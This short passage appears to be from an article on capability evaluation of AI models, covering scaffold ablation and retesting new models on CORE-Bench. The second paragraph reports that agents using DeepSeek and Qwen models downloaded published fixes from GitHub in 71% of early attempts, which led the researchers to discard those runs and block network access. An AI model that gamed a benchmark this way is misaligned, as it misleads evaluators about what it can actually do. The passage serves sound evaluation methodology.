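When an evaluator needs to know the most a model can do, for example to judge whether it is dangerous, it is worth testing a critic on tasks the model solves only some of the time. Anthropic's engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically, but could not match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time was more informative. The evaluator should repeat the test for each new model, because Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 had opposite results on CORE-Bench.

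Web access needs particular care. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.
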